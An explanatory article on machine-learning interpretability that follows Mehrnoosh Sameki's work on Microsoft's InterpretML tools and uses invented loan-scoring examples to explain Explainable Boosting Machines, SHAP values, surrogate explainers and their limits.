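# Mehrnoosh Sameki on model interpretability: InterpretML and interpret-community

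## Sameki's work at Microsoft and her case for explaining models

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model behaves. Such a model is a program that learns from many past cases to make predictions about new ones. A bank's model, for instance, uses what the bank knows about a loan applicant to predict whether they will repay. The prediction is a number, and a loan officer who has only that number can't tell the applicant why it is low. InterpretML is a set of free, open-source tools from Microsoft for finding the reasons behind a model's predictions. Mehrnoosh Sameki is the product manager who led the work of making those tools usable for Microsoft's customers.

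Sameki earned a doctorate in computer science at Boston University and worked as a data scientist in online retail. According to the speaker's note for her talk *Responsible AI*, probably from 2020, she led the product efforts on InterpretML and Fairlearn, a companion toolkit for measuring fairness, and their integration into Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for training and running models. Samuel Jenkins, Harsha Nori, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana developed InterpretML. In *Mehrnoosh Sameki*, her biography for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2024, she calls herself a contributor to InterpretML and a co-founder of Fairlearn. By then she was leading Azure's tools for evaluating generative AI. In May 2025, as a principal PM manager, she co-wrote Microsoft's *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry*, which announced a product for testing and monitoring AI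 agents.

### One loan applicant, two kinds of model

The distinctions Sameki relies on are easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. A bank scores applicants on four features, meaning the input fields of its model: income, debt payments as a share of income, years in the current job, and payments missed in the past year. Everyone starts with 50 points. An applicant gains half a point for each $1,000 of income and 2 points for each year in the job, and loses 0.8 of a point for each percentage point of the debt ratio and 15 points for each missed payment. The bank lends at 40 points or more. One applicant earns $48,000, spends 40% of it on debt, has held her job for four years and has missed one payment. Her score is

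50 + 24 − 32 + 8 − 15 = 35,

and the bank turns her down.

This points table is a glass-box model. Anyone can read its structure directly, and the sum above is at once the prediction and its explanation. It is less obvious which feature the bank should name as the reason. Debt took away the most points, but nearly everyone has some debt and loses points for it. Suppose the bank's average applicant scores 63, and that one applicant in five has missed a single payment while the others have missed none. The comparison then looks like this:

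| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $48,000 | $60,000 | −6 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | 30% | −8 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −12 |

The four differences add up to −28, the gap between 63 and 35. By this measure, the missed payment is the main reason and debt comes second. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things, and a bank that reports one should know what it measures.

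The table is a local explanation, which shows how the features contributed to one prediction. A global explanation shows which features matter to the model's predictions overall, and is often calculated by averaging the size of each feature's contribution across all applicants. For missed payments, four applicants in five are 3 points above the average and the fifth is 12 points below, so the average size is 4.8 points. If debt ratios are on average 12 percentage points from the mean, the average size for debt is 9.6 points. Debt therefore matters twice as much as missed payments to the model overall, but it mattered less than the missed payment to this applicant's score. If the bank copied its global ranking into her refusal letter, the letter would wrongly rank debt above the missed payment.

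Now suppose the bank buys its scores from a vendor and can't see the points table, or its model adds up several hundred decision trees and nobody could follow the sum. The analyst then has to treat it as a black-box model and explain it by changing a field, running the model again and seeing how the score changes. This is harder when features interact. Suppose removing the missed payment adds 4 points, cutting the debt ratio to 30% adds 3, and doing both adds 20. Thirteen of those points come from the combination, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing them between the two features. SHAP, a family of methods that InterpretML includes, takes its rule from game theory. A method with a different rule can explain the same applicant's score differently.

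In her slides for *Responsible ML*, a Data Council conference talk marked SF20 and so probably from 2020, Sameki says that models designed to be interpretable offer "lossless explainability", while methods that can explain any system offer "approximate explainability". Her lossless group consists of linear models (the points table is one), decision trees, rule lists and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up one learned curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. She illustrates this group with a small decision tree that uses fever and internal bleeding to choose between "Stay Home" and "Go to Hospital". Her approximate group includes SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and sensitivity analysis. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case, while partial dependence and sensitivity analysis track how predictions change with the inputs.

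"Lossless" is accurate, but it means only that the explanation omits nothing that affects the model's score. A decision tree with two questions is lossless, but so is one with ten thousand, which no loan officer would read. "Approximate" doesn't indicate the size of the error, which could be trivial for one model and serious for another.

The slides present the two approaches side by side, but Caruana, one of the people behind the software, gave firmer advice. In a tutorial for a university class that December, Caruana (2020) advised anyone who has the training data, trains the model and has to debug it to use a glass-box method such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, because exact explanations make debugging faster and people can edit such a model to correct bias and errors. His advice fits the bank with its own points table, whereas the bank that buys its scores has little choice but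 to examine the model from outside.

### The white paper of 2020

Sameki made her general case in a white paper dated 18 May 2020, written with Sarah Bird and Kathleen Walker. They call interpretability "intelligibility" and treat it as a human-centred matter with no single solution. The loan example plainly supports them, because one chart won't serve everyone involved. The data scientist wants to know what drives the model overall, the loan officer wants to know about the application under review, and the applicant mostly wants to know what she could change before she applies again.

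This was a common view at Microsoft. The researchers who announced the software in Microsoft's *Creating AI glass boxes* also ruled out a "one-size-fits-all" approach, saying that intelligibility depends on many variables and human factors. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, two Microsoft researchers, use the same phrase in their book chapter *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, where they call intelligibility "fundamentally human-centered" and hard to pin down. They add that the literature has plenty of techniques, but many more open questions about how to give people the information they need for their goals.

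The white paper lists five uses for intelligibility. The first is debugging, and the case for it is strong. Suppose the bank's data scientists find that missed payments raise the score. Perhaps the only people in the old records who got a loan after missing a payment were those a branch manager had vouched for, and they repaid. A model that learned this pattern could do well on every accuracy test that draws on the same records. A global explanation would quickly expose the problem, provided somebody who knows lending looks at it.

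The next step, fairness assessment, needs more care. An explanation can show that a model relies on age, or on a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, but not that the model is worse at judging some people than others. Sameki's slides give the example of a screening model for loans or jobs that picks good candidates much more reliably among white men than among other groups. The points table could have this fault even though its four features look harmless. To find it, the bank has to compare error rates between groups, which it can do with Fairlearn. The user chooses a sensitive attribute and a performance metric, and the tool reports the disparity in performance and in predictions. Sameki's slides list interpretability and fairness as separate tools under the heading "Understand", which seems right, because an explanation suggests where to look for unfairness and the comparison between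 groups measures it.

The third use is collaboration between people and AI systems. A loan officer who sees only a score of 35 can follow it or ignore it. If the officer also sees that a missed payment lowered the score by 15 points, and knows that the bank's own system failed that month, the officer has good reason to overrule the model. This helps only if the explanation accurately describes the model. An officer given a wrong explanation will overrule the wrong cases, and will do so more confidently than with no explanation.

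The fourth purpose is compliance. InterpretML's website also recommends the toolkit for audits "to meet compliance with regulatory requirements", although an explanation of this kind may not satisfy a particular law. The last item covers high-risk uses such as medicine, lending and the courts, where failure at the other four purposes does the most harm, so it isn't really a fifth purpose.

These arguments give good reasons for wanting explanations, but they don't show that a particular method produces one a person can rely on. In the launch announcement, Microsoft's researchers advise data scientists to run several methods and check whether the results agree, as a guide to how far to trust them. This is sensible, but two methods can agree and both mislead if they probe the model with the same unrealistic inputs. Methods can also disagree while both are correct, as with the applicant's debt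 and her missed payment, where the difference came entirely from the choice of comparison.

### How the packages fit together

The InterpretML project has several parts. Sameki describes the main Python package, interpret, as containing both glass-box and black-box methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the bank's). Another package, interpret-community, adds more techniques for tabular data, and interpret-text covers written text.

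DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, instead describes changes to the same applicant's inputs that would have changed her result. She would have passed with no missed payment (50 points), an income of $58,000 (exactly 40), or a debt ratio of 33% (40.6). "Diverse" means that DiCE offers several such changes, which is useful because she can't undo the missed payment but might be able to pay down a debt.

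The fifth piece, azureml-interpret, is a wrapper that makes interpret and interpret-community available inside Azure Machine Learning. According to Microsoft's unsigned documentation page *interpret Package*, it uses the techniques in interpret-community and can report importance for both raw and engineered features. Engineered features are the columns that data scientists derive from the original ones. If the bank splits "type of employment" into six yes-or-no columns, the applicant will want to hear about her employment as a whole, and six separate scores won't help her. InterpretML's *Welcome to interpret-community's documentation!* describes interpret-community as an experimental repository that extends interpret with tools for real-world datasets. A bank's risk department might reasonably want to know that a commercial cloud service took its explanation methods from a package that its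 own maintainers label experimental. The explanation dashboard, a web interface to interpret-community that displays the charts, is in the repository of Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox.

The black-box explainers only need a model that takes rows of data and returns predictions. Sameki lists support for models from the common Python libraries (scikit-learn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras) and for any Python model that follows scikit-learn's prediction convention. Because the explainers use only a model's inputs and predictions, they work with many kinds of model but have no access to the reasoning inside them.

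Her slides also describe the workflow in Azure. The data scientist trains a model and creates an explainer for it, stores the explanations in the run history (Azure's record of training runs), then registers the explainer and uses it on new predictions. Fairness metrics go into the same run history, so a reviewer can find both in one place. The first steps don't require the cloud. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* starts with an example that runs on the user's own machine, without contacting Azure, using a small, well-known breast cancer dataset.

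In an episode of the AI Show, a Microsoft video series, Sameki presented explanation at two stages, during training and after deployment. During training, explanations are for the team building the model, which can still fix the problems it finds. For people who apply after deployment, Microsoft's documentation describes a scoring explainer, which the bank deploys alongside the model. When the bank enters an applicant's form, the model returns 35 and the explainer returns the contributions behind that number. If the explainer compares each applicant with an average, the bank has to replace it whenever it retrains the model on new records. Otherwise the explainer will keep comparing this year's applicants with last year's average.

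## Explainable Boosting Machines, a model built to be readable

The bank's points table gives half a point for each extra $1,000 of income, whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $200,000. Repayment records rarely follow straight lines like that. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the glass-box model that Microsoft's researchers built for InterpretML, also adds up one contribution per feature, but it learns a curve for each feature instead of using a fixed rate. It is a modern form of the generalized additive model, which, as Caruana recounts, the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani developed at Stanford in the late 1980s. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its formula, which with the pair terms included is

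g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

In a model that predicts whether the bank's loan officers would approve an application, y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of approval. The intercept β0 is a starting value that every applicant gets. The curve fj turns xj, the applicant's value for feature j, into a contribution. The term fij does the same for a pair of features, so it is a surface, which analysts usually view as a heat map. The link function g converts a probability p, which can't go below 0 or above 1, to a scale without limits. For yes-or-no outcomes that scale is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at an even chance and negative below it.

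Suppose the model uses only income and debt ratio. For one invented applicant the intercept is −1.0, income contributes +0.8, debt −0.5, and the interaction between them +0.2:

−1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.5.

A log-odds of −0.5 is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. As with the points table, the sum both produces and explains the prediction, because the model looked up three contributions, added them to the intercept and converted the result. However, the explanation is exact only in log-odds. Adding income's 0.8 to the intercept first raises the probability by 18 percentage points, from 0.27 to 0.45, while adding it last raises it by 16. If a loan officer asks how many percentage points income contributed, the answer therefore depends on the order in which the contributions are added.

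The analyst gets the global explanation as before, by averaging the sizes of the contributions and ignoring their signs. If income contributes +0.8, −0.9, +0.3 and −0.2 for four people, the plain average is zero, which would make income look irrelevant, but the average size is 0.55. If debt contributes −0.5, +0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, its average size is 0.30, so income ranks first. The ranking doesn't show the direction or shape of each effect, so the analyst has to look at the curves for those.

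### How the model learns its curves

Training starts from a constant and improves it through thousands of tiny corrections. The program compares its current predictions with the recorded outcomes and fits a small decision tree to the errors, using only income. The tree might split incomes at $35,000 and $80,000 and assign a correction to each of the three ranges. The program multiplies the corrections by the learning rate, a fraction such as 0.01, and adds them to the model. It then recalculates the errors, fits a tree using only the debt ratio, and continues through the other features before repeating the cycle.

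Explainable Boosting Machines use gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, a popular black-box program. Each of their trees uses only one feature, whereas XGBoost's trees normally mix several. For example, adding up thousands of trees that depend only on income gives a single step-shaped curve that also depends only on income, which the model can store as a lookup table.

The rotation and the low learning rate matter when features overlap. High earners often have low debt ratios, so either feature could account for many of the same errors. If the first income tree made its full correction, little error would be left for the debt trees to correct. With steps of 1%, the model trains on both features while most of the error remains. Nori and colleagues set the rate low so that the order of the features doesn't matter.

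One set of records can also produce an accidental bump in a curve. Bagging reduces this by training on many random samples of the records and averaging the results. For the best accuracy and interpretability, Nori and colleagues recommended 100 outer and 100 inner samples, with 5,000 rounds of boosting. The developers had set lighter defaults at the time for speed.

The program looks for interactions between features only after it has fitted the single-feature curves. As Caruana describes it, it freezes those curves and calculates the errors that remain. A dataset with 46 features, like the pneumonia records he uses as a case study, has 1,035 possible pairs, far too many to include. An algorithm called FAST ranks the pairs by how well each would fit the remaining errors, and the user decides how many to keep. The same round-robin boosting then fits a surface to each of those pairs.

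Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, objects that this ranking can miss pairs whose features have little effect separately. His experiments suggest that this lowers performance only slightly. On an artificial dataset with two such pairs hidden among 100 features, the EBM scored 0.956 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.960 for the method he designed to find them and 0.881 for XGBoost. The EBM also can't model interactions among three or more features directly, because its formula has no term for them. Krishnamoorthy included a dataset built on three-way patterns, but all six models he tested, including XGBoost, did little better than chance, so the results don't show how much the EBM loses by leaving these interactions out.

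### Accuracy

The comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen application that the officers approved a higher score than a randomly chosen one that they refused. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't measure whether applications with a predicted 38% chance of approval are approved 38% of the time.

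In InterpretML's own table, the EBM scores .928 on Adult Income, a census dataset, compared with .927 for XGBoost and .907 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The EBM is first or tied for first on all five datasets. This is early evidence from the people who built the model, and they didn't tune the competitors. In the 2019 version, which used default settings throughout, LightGBM (another boosted-tree program) scored .685 on credit-card fraud, while logistic regression scored .979. A gap that large probably reflects unsuitable settings more than a weak method.

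*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51 and tried up to 200 random settings for each model. The EBM's developers supplied the ranges for their own model's settings. Models are ranked by Elo rating, as in chess, and a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, reprints the leaderboard as of October 2026. The last column below shows how much lower the best model's error is on each dataset, as an average percentage of the listed model's error, using the tuned version where there is one.

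| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned | Gap to the best error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,191.5 | 1,220.4 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost | 1,209.0 | 1,336.0 | 18.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (top of the table) | 1,957.2 | – | 4.4% |

With default settings, the EBM and XGBoost perform about equally well, much as in the project's own table. Tuning helps XGBoost more, giving it a lead of 116 points, equivalent to winning on about two datasets in three. The tuned EBM trails by 317 points on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price, so its deficit must be smaller on the other 38, where the task is to choose a category. Krishnamoorthy's results on 24 real yes-or-no datasets fit this pattern. After tuning, the mean AUROCs were .9080 for the EBM, .9079 for XGBoost and .9094 for LightGBM.

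*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The EBM was clearly the best of them at predicting quantities, though this is also the task where it falls furthest behind XGBoost. For yes-or-no outcomes, it had a slight edge over the other interpretable methods.

InterpretML's claim that EBMs are as accurate as "state-of-the-art techniques" such as random forests and boosted trees is thus still roughly right for a decision like the bank's, except that those techniques are no longer state of the art. The models now at the top of TabArena are mostly neural networks that their developers trained in advance for use on new tables, and they beat both boosted trees and EBMs by a wide margin. How much accuracy the bank would lose by using an EBM depends on its own records, and it can find out by training both an EBM and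 the alternative on them.

### What a lossless explanation leaves open

Sameki's word "lossless" fits the sum above, but an exact explanation of a model can still be a poor description of the data behind it, or hard to read.

Suppose the bank's data contain both annual and monthly income, which carry the same information. Contributions of +0.8 and 0, +0.4 and +0.4, or +1.2 and −0.4 all give the same prediction, and each pair exactly explains a model that contains it. An EBM trains on its features in rotation, which pushes it towards the even split. That is a reasonable convention, but in the global ranking both income features, at 0.4 each, could fall below a debt ratio worth 0.5. An analyst who reads only the top of the list would then conclude that debt matters more than income.

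Chang, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2020) studied this with real data in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (GAMs are generalized additive models). They trained an ordinary EBM and a greedy variant that always picks the feature that reduces the error most. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the two predicted reoffending about equally well, but the greedy model's curve for race was almost flat, while the ordinary EBM's showed a clear effect. Correlated features can carry the effect of race instead, so a flat curve doesn't mean the model is free of racial bias. For the same reason, a bank that deletes the age curve from its EBM may leave much of age's influence in the curve for years in the job.

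Other ways of training additive models also produce conflicting curves. On COMPAS, an older method that fits smooth curves showed risk rising strongly with the length of a defendant's stay in custody, while a method that penalises jumps showed no effect. Their AUROCs were .743 and .742, with variation of more than .01 between repeated runs, so the user can't decide which curve to believe by comparing accuracy.

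Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models such as the EBM, partly because they pick up abrupt changes that smoother methods miss. In intensive-care records, the EBM's curve for a measure of lung function showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The bank could have the same problem at its average income, $60,000, if clerks left the field blank for a particular kind of customer, and a smooth curve would hide it.

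But an EBM can also show jumps that aren't in the true relationship. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225. In a test of how well each method recovered known curves in the worst case, the EBM averaged 38 out of 100, behind the jump-penalising method at 54 and an additive version of XGBoost at 52. A jump is therefore a good reason to inspect the records at that value, but it isn't enough to support a claim about borrowers.

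The remaining problem is size. Krishnamoorthy counted an average of 3,273 table cells in each fitted EBM, close to the 3,415 end-points in LightGBM's trees. His own compact model had 120. The count is unfair to EBMs in one respect, as he partly concedes, because a reader takes in a curve at a glance rather than cell by cell. Interaction surfaces are harder to read. If ten of them involve income, the income curve alone doesn't show the effect of a pay rise, because the rise also changes the applicant's position on all ten surfaces. Even in the two-feature example, income's contribution could be 0.8 or 1.0, depending on whether it includes the interaction's 0.2.

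### Glass-box models or later explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on black boxes, even ones that come with explanations. One reason she gives in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation always matched the black box, the user could use it instead of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

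An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a second model could copy its predictions quite well using a rule about race, and would then "explain" the first by a feature it never used. This argument is strongest against surrogates, the models trained to copy a black box, which Rudin has in mind when she defines an explanation. It applies less directly to SHAP, which divides the black box's own prediction among its input features.

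Rudin's other main argument is that for structured data with meaningful features, there is usually no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. TabArena doesn't quite test this claim, although the large lead of its top models seems to refute it. Erickson and colleagues compare models on fixed tables, without any further work on the features, whereas Rudin describes a process in which people read the model, find faults in the data and train it again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. That is only one project, described by someone with a position to defend, but the filled-in value of 332 is the kind of fault she means.

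A large EBM might not satisfy her. She counts additive structure among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, but also points out that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. The bank's model is within that limit with its four curves, but a model with 46 curves and a set of heat maps is well over it.

Caruana agrees with Rudin about the bank that trains its own model, but he lists four situations in which black-box explanation is unavoidable: the user has no access to the training data, somebody else supplied the model, the job requires a particular black-box model, or the user needs to understand a complex pipeline from end to end. Rudin would question who created these situations, since a requirement to use a neural network is somebody's decision, and she argues that vendors keep models secret partly because they can charge for them. A bank that buys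 its scores could instead train an EBM on its own repayment records, which would help future applicants. But the woman it turned down last week still wouldn't know why the vendor's model scored her as it did, and an approximate explanation may be the only one available to her.

Sameki offers both kinds of tool, which makes sense for customers in either position. This approach is closer to Caruana's view than to Rudin's, though it doesn't rank the tools as he does. A customer who already has a black box in Azure can add an explainer in a few lines of code, and nothing in that workflow requires them to check whether an EBM would have done the job as well. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never even try to build an interpretable model. A bank that has its own records can try one quickly. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, tuning an EBM took 21 seconds on average, compared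 with 8 for XGBoost.

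## SHAP and surrogate explanations of black-box models in Azure

With an Explainable Boosting Machine, a bank can add up the model's curves to see how it reached a score. If the bank buys its scores from a vendor, it can only run applicants through the model, change some of their details and compare the results. SHAP turns these comparisons into one contribution per feature. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP divides the prediction among the features in the same way.

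Suppose a model predicts the probability of repayment from two features, A and B. Its output is 0.3 with neither feature known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.8 with both. Together the features raise the output by 0.5, but the amount each one adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
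| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full 0.5. On their own, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from combining them, and the averaging splits it equally. The same rule applies to the earlier applicant, who would gain 4 points without her missed payment, 3 with a lower debt ratio and 20 with both. Each feature gets half of the extra 13 points, for a total of 10.5 for the missed payment and 9.5 for the debt ratio.

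With n features, the value for feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S of the other features. The output with only the features in S known is v(S), so the second bracket is the amount that i adds to that group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Four features have 16 possible groups and 46 features have about 70 trillion, so software for larger models has to take shortcuts.

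Microsoft's documentation credits SHAP with "consistency, accuracy, and fairness", words that a bank could easily misread. Accuracy here means that the features' contributions add up to the prediction, which may be wrong. Fairness refers to how SHAP divides credit for the prediction among the features, and that division can be fair even if the model discriminates against women.

### What stands in for an unknown feature

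A model needs a value for every feature, so it can't produce an output "with only A known". SHAP usually fills in the missing values from background data, a sample of other applicants. It keeps this applicant's value for A, takes B from each background applicant in turn and averages the predictions. The output with neither feature known is the average prediction for the background sample.

Every SHAP value is therefore a comparison, and it changes with the sample. For a model that only adds, like the bank's points table, a feature's SHAP value is the applicant's points for it minus the background average. Compared with all applicants, the woman who scored 35 lost most from her missed payment. Suppose the bank compares her instead with people who only just passed, and that they average $50,000 of income, a 35% debt ratio, four years in the job and 0.8 missed payments:

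| Feature | Against all applicants (average 63) | Against narrow passes (average 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | −1 |
| Debt ratio | −8 | −4 |
| Years in job | −2 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −3 |
| Total | −28 | −8 |

Debt is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. If she wants to know why others were narrowly approved and she wasn't, the right-hand column is the better answer. In Microsoft's examples, the data scientist passes the training data to the explainer, which suits a general comparison with past applicants. A bank that quotes a SHAP value should know which group it compared the applicant with.

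Borrowing values can also create impossible applicants. If the records hold both annual and monthly income, SHAP may test an applicant who earns $4,000 a month and $90,000 a year. It could avoid this by borrowing only from applicants who match the values already known, but that changes what the contributions mean. Suppose the model uses only annual income, which lowers the score by 6 points. With free borrowing, annual income gets −6 and monthly income gets 0. With matched borrowing, knowing either figure reveals the other, so each gets −3, and monthly income appears to have lowered the score even though the model doesn't use it. Free borrowing is therefore better for finding out what the model uses. The choice could determine whether the chart shows an effect for an unused field such as ethnicity.

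### The explainers in interpret-community

The package's TabularExplainer picks a SHAP method to suit the model. According to Interpret-Community's *Supported Models*, it uses a fast tree-specific algorithm for tree-based models, an approximation called DeepExplainer for neural networks, and a linear method, with an option to account for correlations between features, for linear models. For any other model, it uses KernelExplainer, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a specially weighted linear regression to the model's outputs.

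The vendor's score would need KernelExplainer, because the other methods can be used only when the type of model is known. KernelExplainer can be slow, since with four features and 100 background applicants, trying every combination takes 16 × 100 = 1,600 predictions for each person explained, or 8 million for 5,000 people. It is also expensive if the vendor charges for each score.

MimicExplainer avoids most of this work by training a surrogate. The data scientist runs a set of records through the black box and trains the surrogate to reproduce its predictions, regardless of whether the borrowers repaid. The explainer then derives its explanation from the surrogate. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.mimic package* calls the black box the teacher and the surrogate the student. The student can be LightGBM, a decision tree or one of two linear models. If there are fewer records than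 columns, the explainer can generate extra examples to train the student. According to PyPI's *azureml-interpret*, a page in the public index of Python packages, MimicExplainer is faster than KernelExplainer but less accurate.

Permutation feature importance measures how much a model's performance falls when one column is shuffled, so that each borrower gets someone else's value. Suppose the bank's model is right about 85% of past borrowers. If shuffling missed payments lowers this to 78%, that feature's importance is 7 percentage points. If shuffling years in the job lowers it to 84%, that feature's importance is 1 point. The method requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions, and it gives no local explanations, because the fall in accuracy is measured across the whole set of borrowers.

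Permutation importance is a useful check on SHAP. If a model had learned an accidental pattern in branch numbers that doesn't recur in new records, branch number would still affect its predictions and get large SHAP values, but shuffling it in the new records wouldn't reduce accuracy. However, permutation importance can understate the importance of overlapping features. If the model uses both annual and monthly income, shuffling one leaves much of the information in the other, so both can look unimportant.

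### Original columns and live predictions

When the bank feeds its model engineered features, such as the six yes-or-no columns for employment type, the explainer first calculates a contribution for each column. Microsoft's instructions describe a second step that combines the contributions of all columns from the same original field. For a self-employed applicant, these might be −3 for "self-employed: yes", −2 for "salaried: no", and +0.5, +0.5, 0 and 0 for the other four columns, which gives employment a total contribution of −4.

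The total is easier to read, but any flaws in the six calculations remain. If SHAP replaces each column separately, some of its test cases will describe people who are both salaried and self-employed, or who have no employment type. Treating employment as one feature from the start could give a different figure from −4.

The addition also works only if each engineered column comes from a single original column. A debt ratio combines two, debt payments and income, and there is no obvious way to divide its contribution between them. By default, Interpret-Community raises an error if a data scientist supplies a custom transformation that takes several columns at once, although an option allows it. A bank can avoid the error by calculating the ratio before it passes the records to the explainer, but the explanation then treats the ratio as a single feature and can't show how much of its contribution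 comes from debt payments and how much from income.

To explain live applications, the data scientist converts the finished explainer into a lighter scoring explainer, saves it to a file and registers that file in Azure alongside the model. A short script then runs the model and the scoring explainer on each new application.

### The dashboard explains a copy

The Responsible AI dashboard, which shows explanations beside error and fairness analyses, needs none of this assembly. For tabular data, the only technique Microsoft's documentation lists is to train a LightGBM surrogate and explain it with SHAP's tree method. This works for many kinds of model and makes it practical to explain the 5,000 records that the dashboard can display. With this method, the charts describe the surrogate even if the bank registers a simple linear model whose contributions it could calculate exactly.

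The documentation defines a global surrogate as "intrinsically interpretable", but that description fits LightGBM poorly. The LightGBM surrogates that Krishnamoorthy fitted had thousands of leaves, too many for anyone to read, so the dashboard also needs SHAP. Errors can therefore arise both when the surrogate departs from the bank's model and when someone misreads the SHAP values.

Fidelity is the usual measure of the copying error. Suppose the surrogate matches the model's decision on 95% of 1,000 applications. For the other 50, it approves someone the model refused or refuses someone the model approved, so the chart explains a decision the model didn't make. These applicants are likely to be close to the pass mark, where a small difference in score changes the decision.

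A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still fail badly on refusals if they are rare. If the bank refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 90% and explains nothing. At 95%, all 50 mismatches could be refusals, in which case half the people the bank refused would have an explanation of why they were approved. The bank should check fidelity on refusals separately, using records that weren't used to train the surrogate.

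In *Question. How good is my surrogate model?*, a user, SamiurRahman1 (2022), asked on the project's GitHub page how to measure this. The project's developer imatiach-msft pointed to a function that reports accuracy for decisions and R² for quantities. R² is the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. The developer warned that "it doesn't tell you how accurate the explanations themselves are", and suggested a glass-box model for anyone who can't accept approximations. Another suggestion was to run Microsoft's error-analysis tool on the surrogate, treating the original model's predictions as the right answers, to find where the two models disagree. That would show the bank whether the disagreements cluster among, say, young applicants.

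Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the original model is right. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Its R² against the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. An analyst studying insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and fit the linear model directly. Part of the gap between the two linear models probably comes from the network's errors, because the best linear copy of a perfect network would also be the best linear model of the costs.

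His housing experiment is more relevant to lending. Eshbaugh trained the surrogate on the middle 80% of homes by income, where its fidelity was about 0.65. On the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes, fidelity fell to 0.29. LightGBM can follow a model much more closely than a straight line can, so the dashboard's figures should be better than these, but it also has to extrapolate to people unlike those in its training data. In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Amazon researchers Zhao and Ma (2025) trained a LightGBM surrogate to mimic the combined forecasting models built by AutoGluon, an automated modelling tool.

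### Limits that better copying won't remove

Even if the surrogate copied the model perfectly, an applicant might not be able to infer the model's behavior from the SHAP contributions. SHAP is complete, meaning that its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is also linear, meaning that its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of model, which neural networks easily satisfy, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This includes inferring how the prediction responds to small changes in the input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could do to get a different outcome.

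A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores people on income alone, the average score is 63, and an applicant who earns $48,000 scores 35. Income's SHAP value must be 35 − 63 = −28, whatever the model does at other incomes. The score might rise with every extra dollar, or it might dip between $48,000 and $52,000 before rising again. The SHAP value is −28 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether a $2,000 pay rise would help.

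The bank can answer her by running the model again with an income of $50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues take a similar approach. They recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which can beat many complex attribution methods. Their theorem shows that SHAP can do no better than guessing if the model is flexible enough, not that it usually does this badly. The simple points table isn't that flexible, because a rise in income always adds half a point per $1,000.

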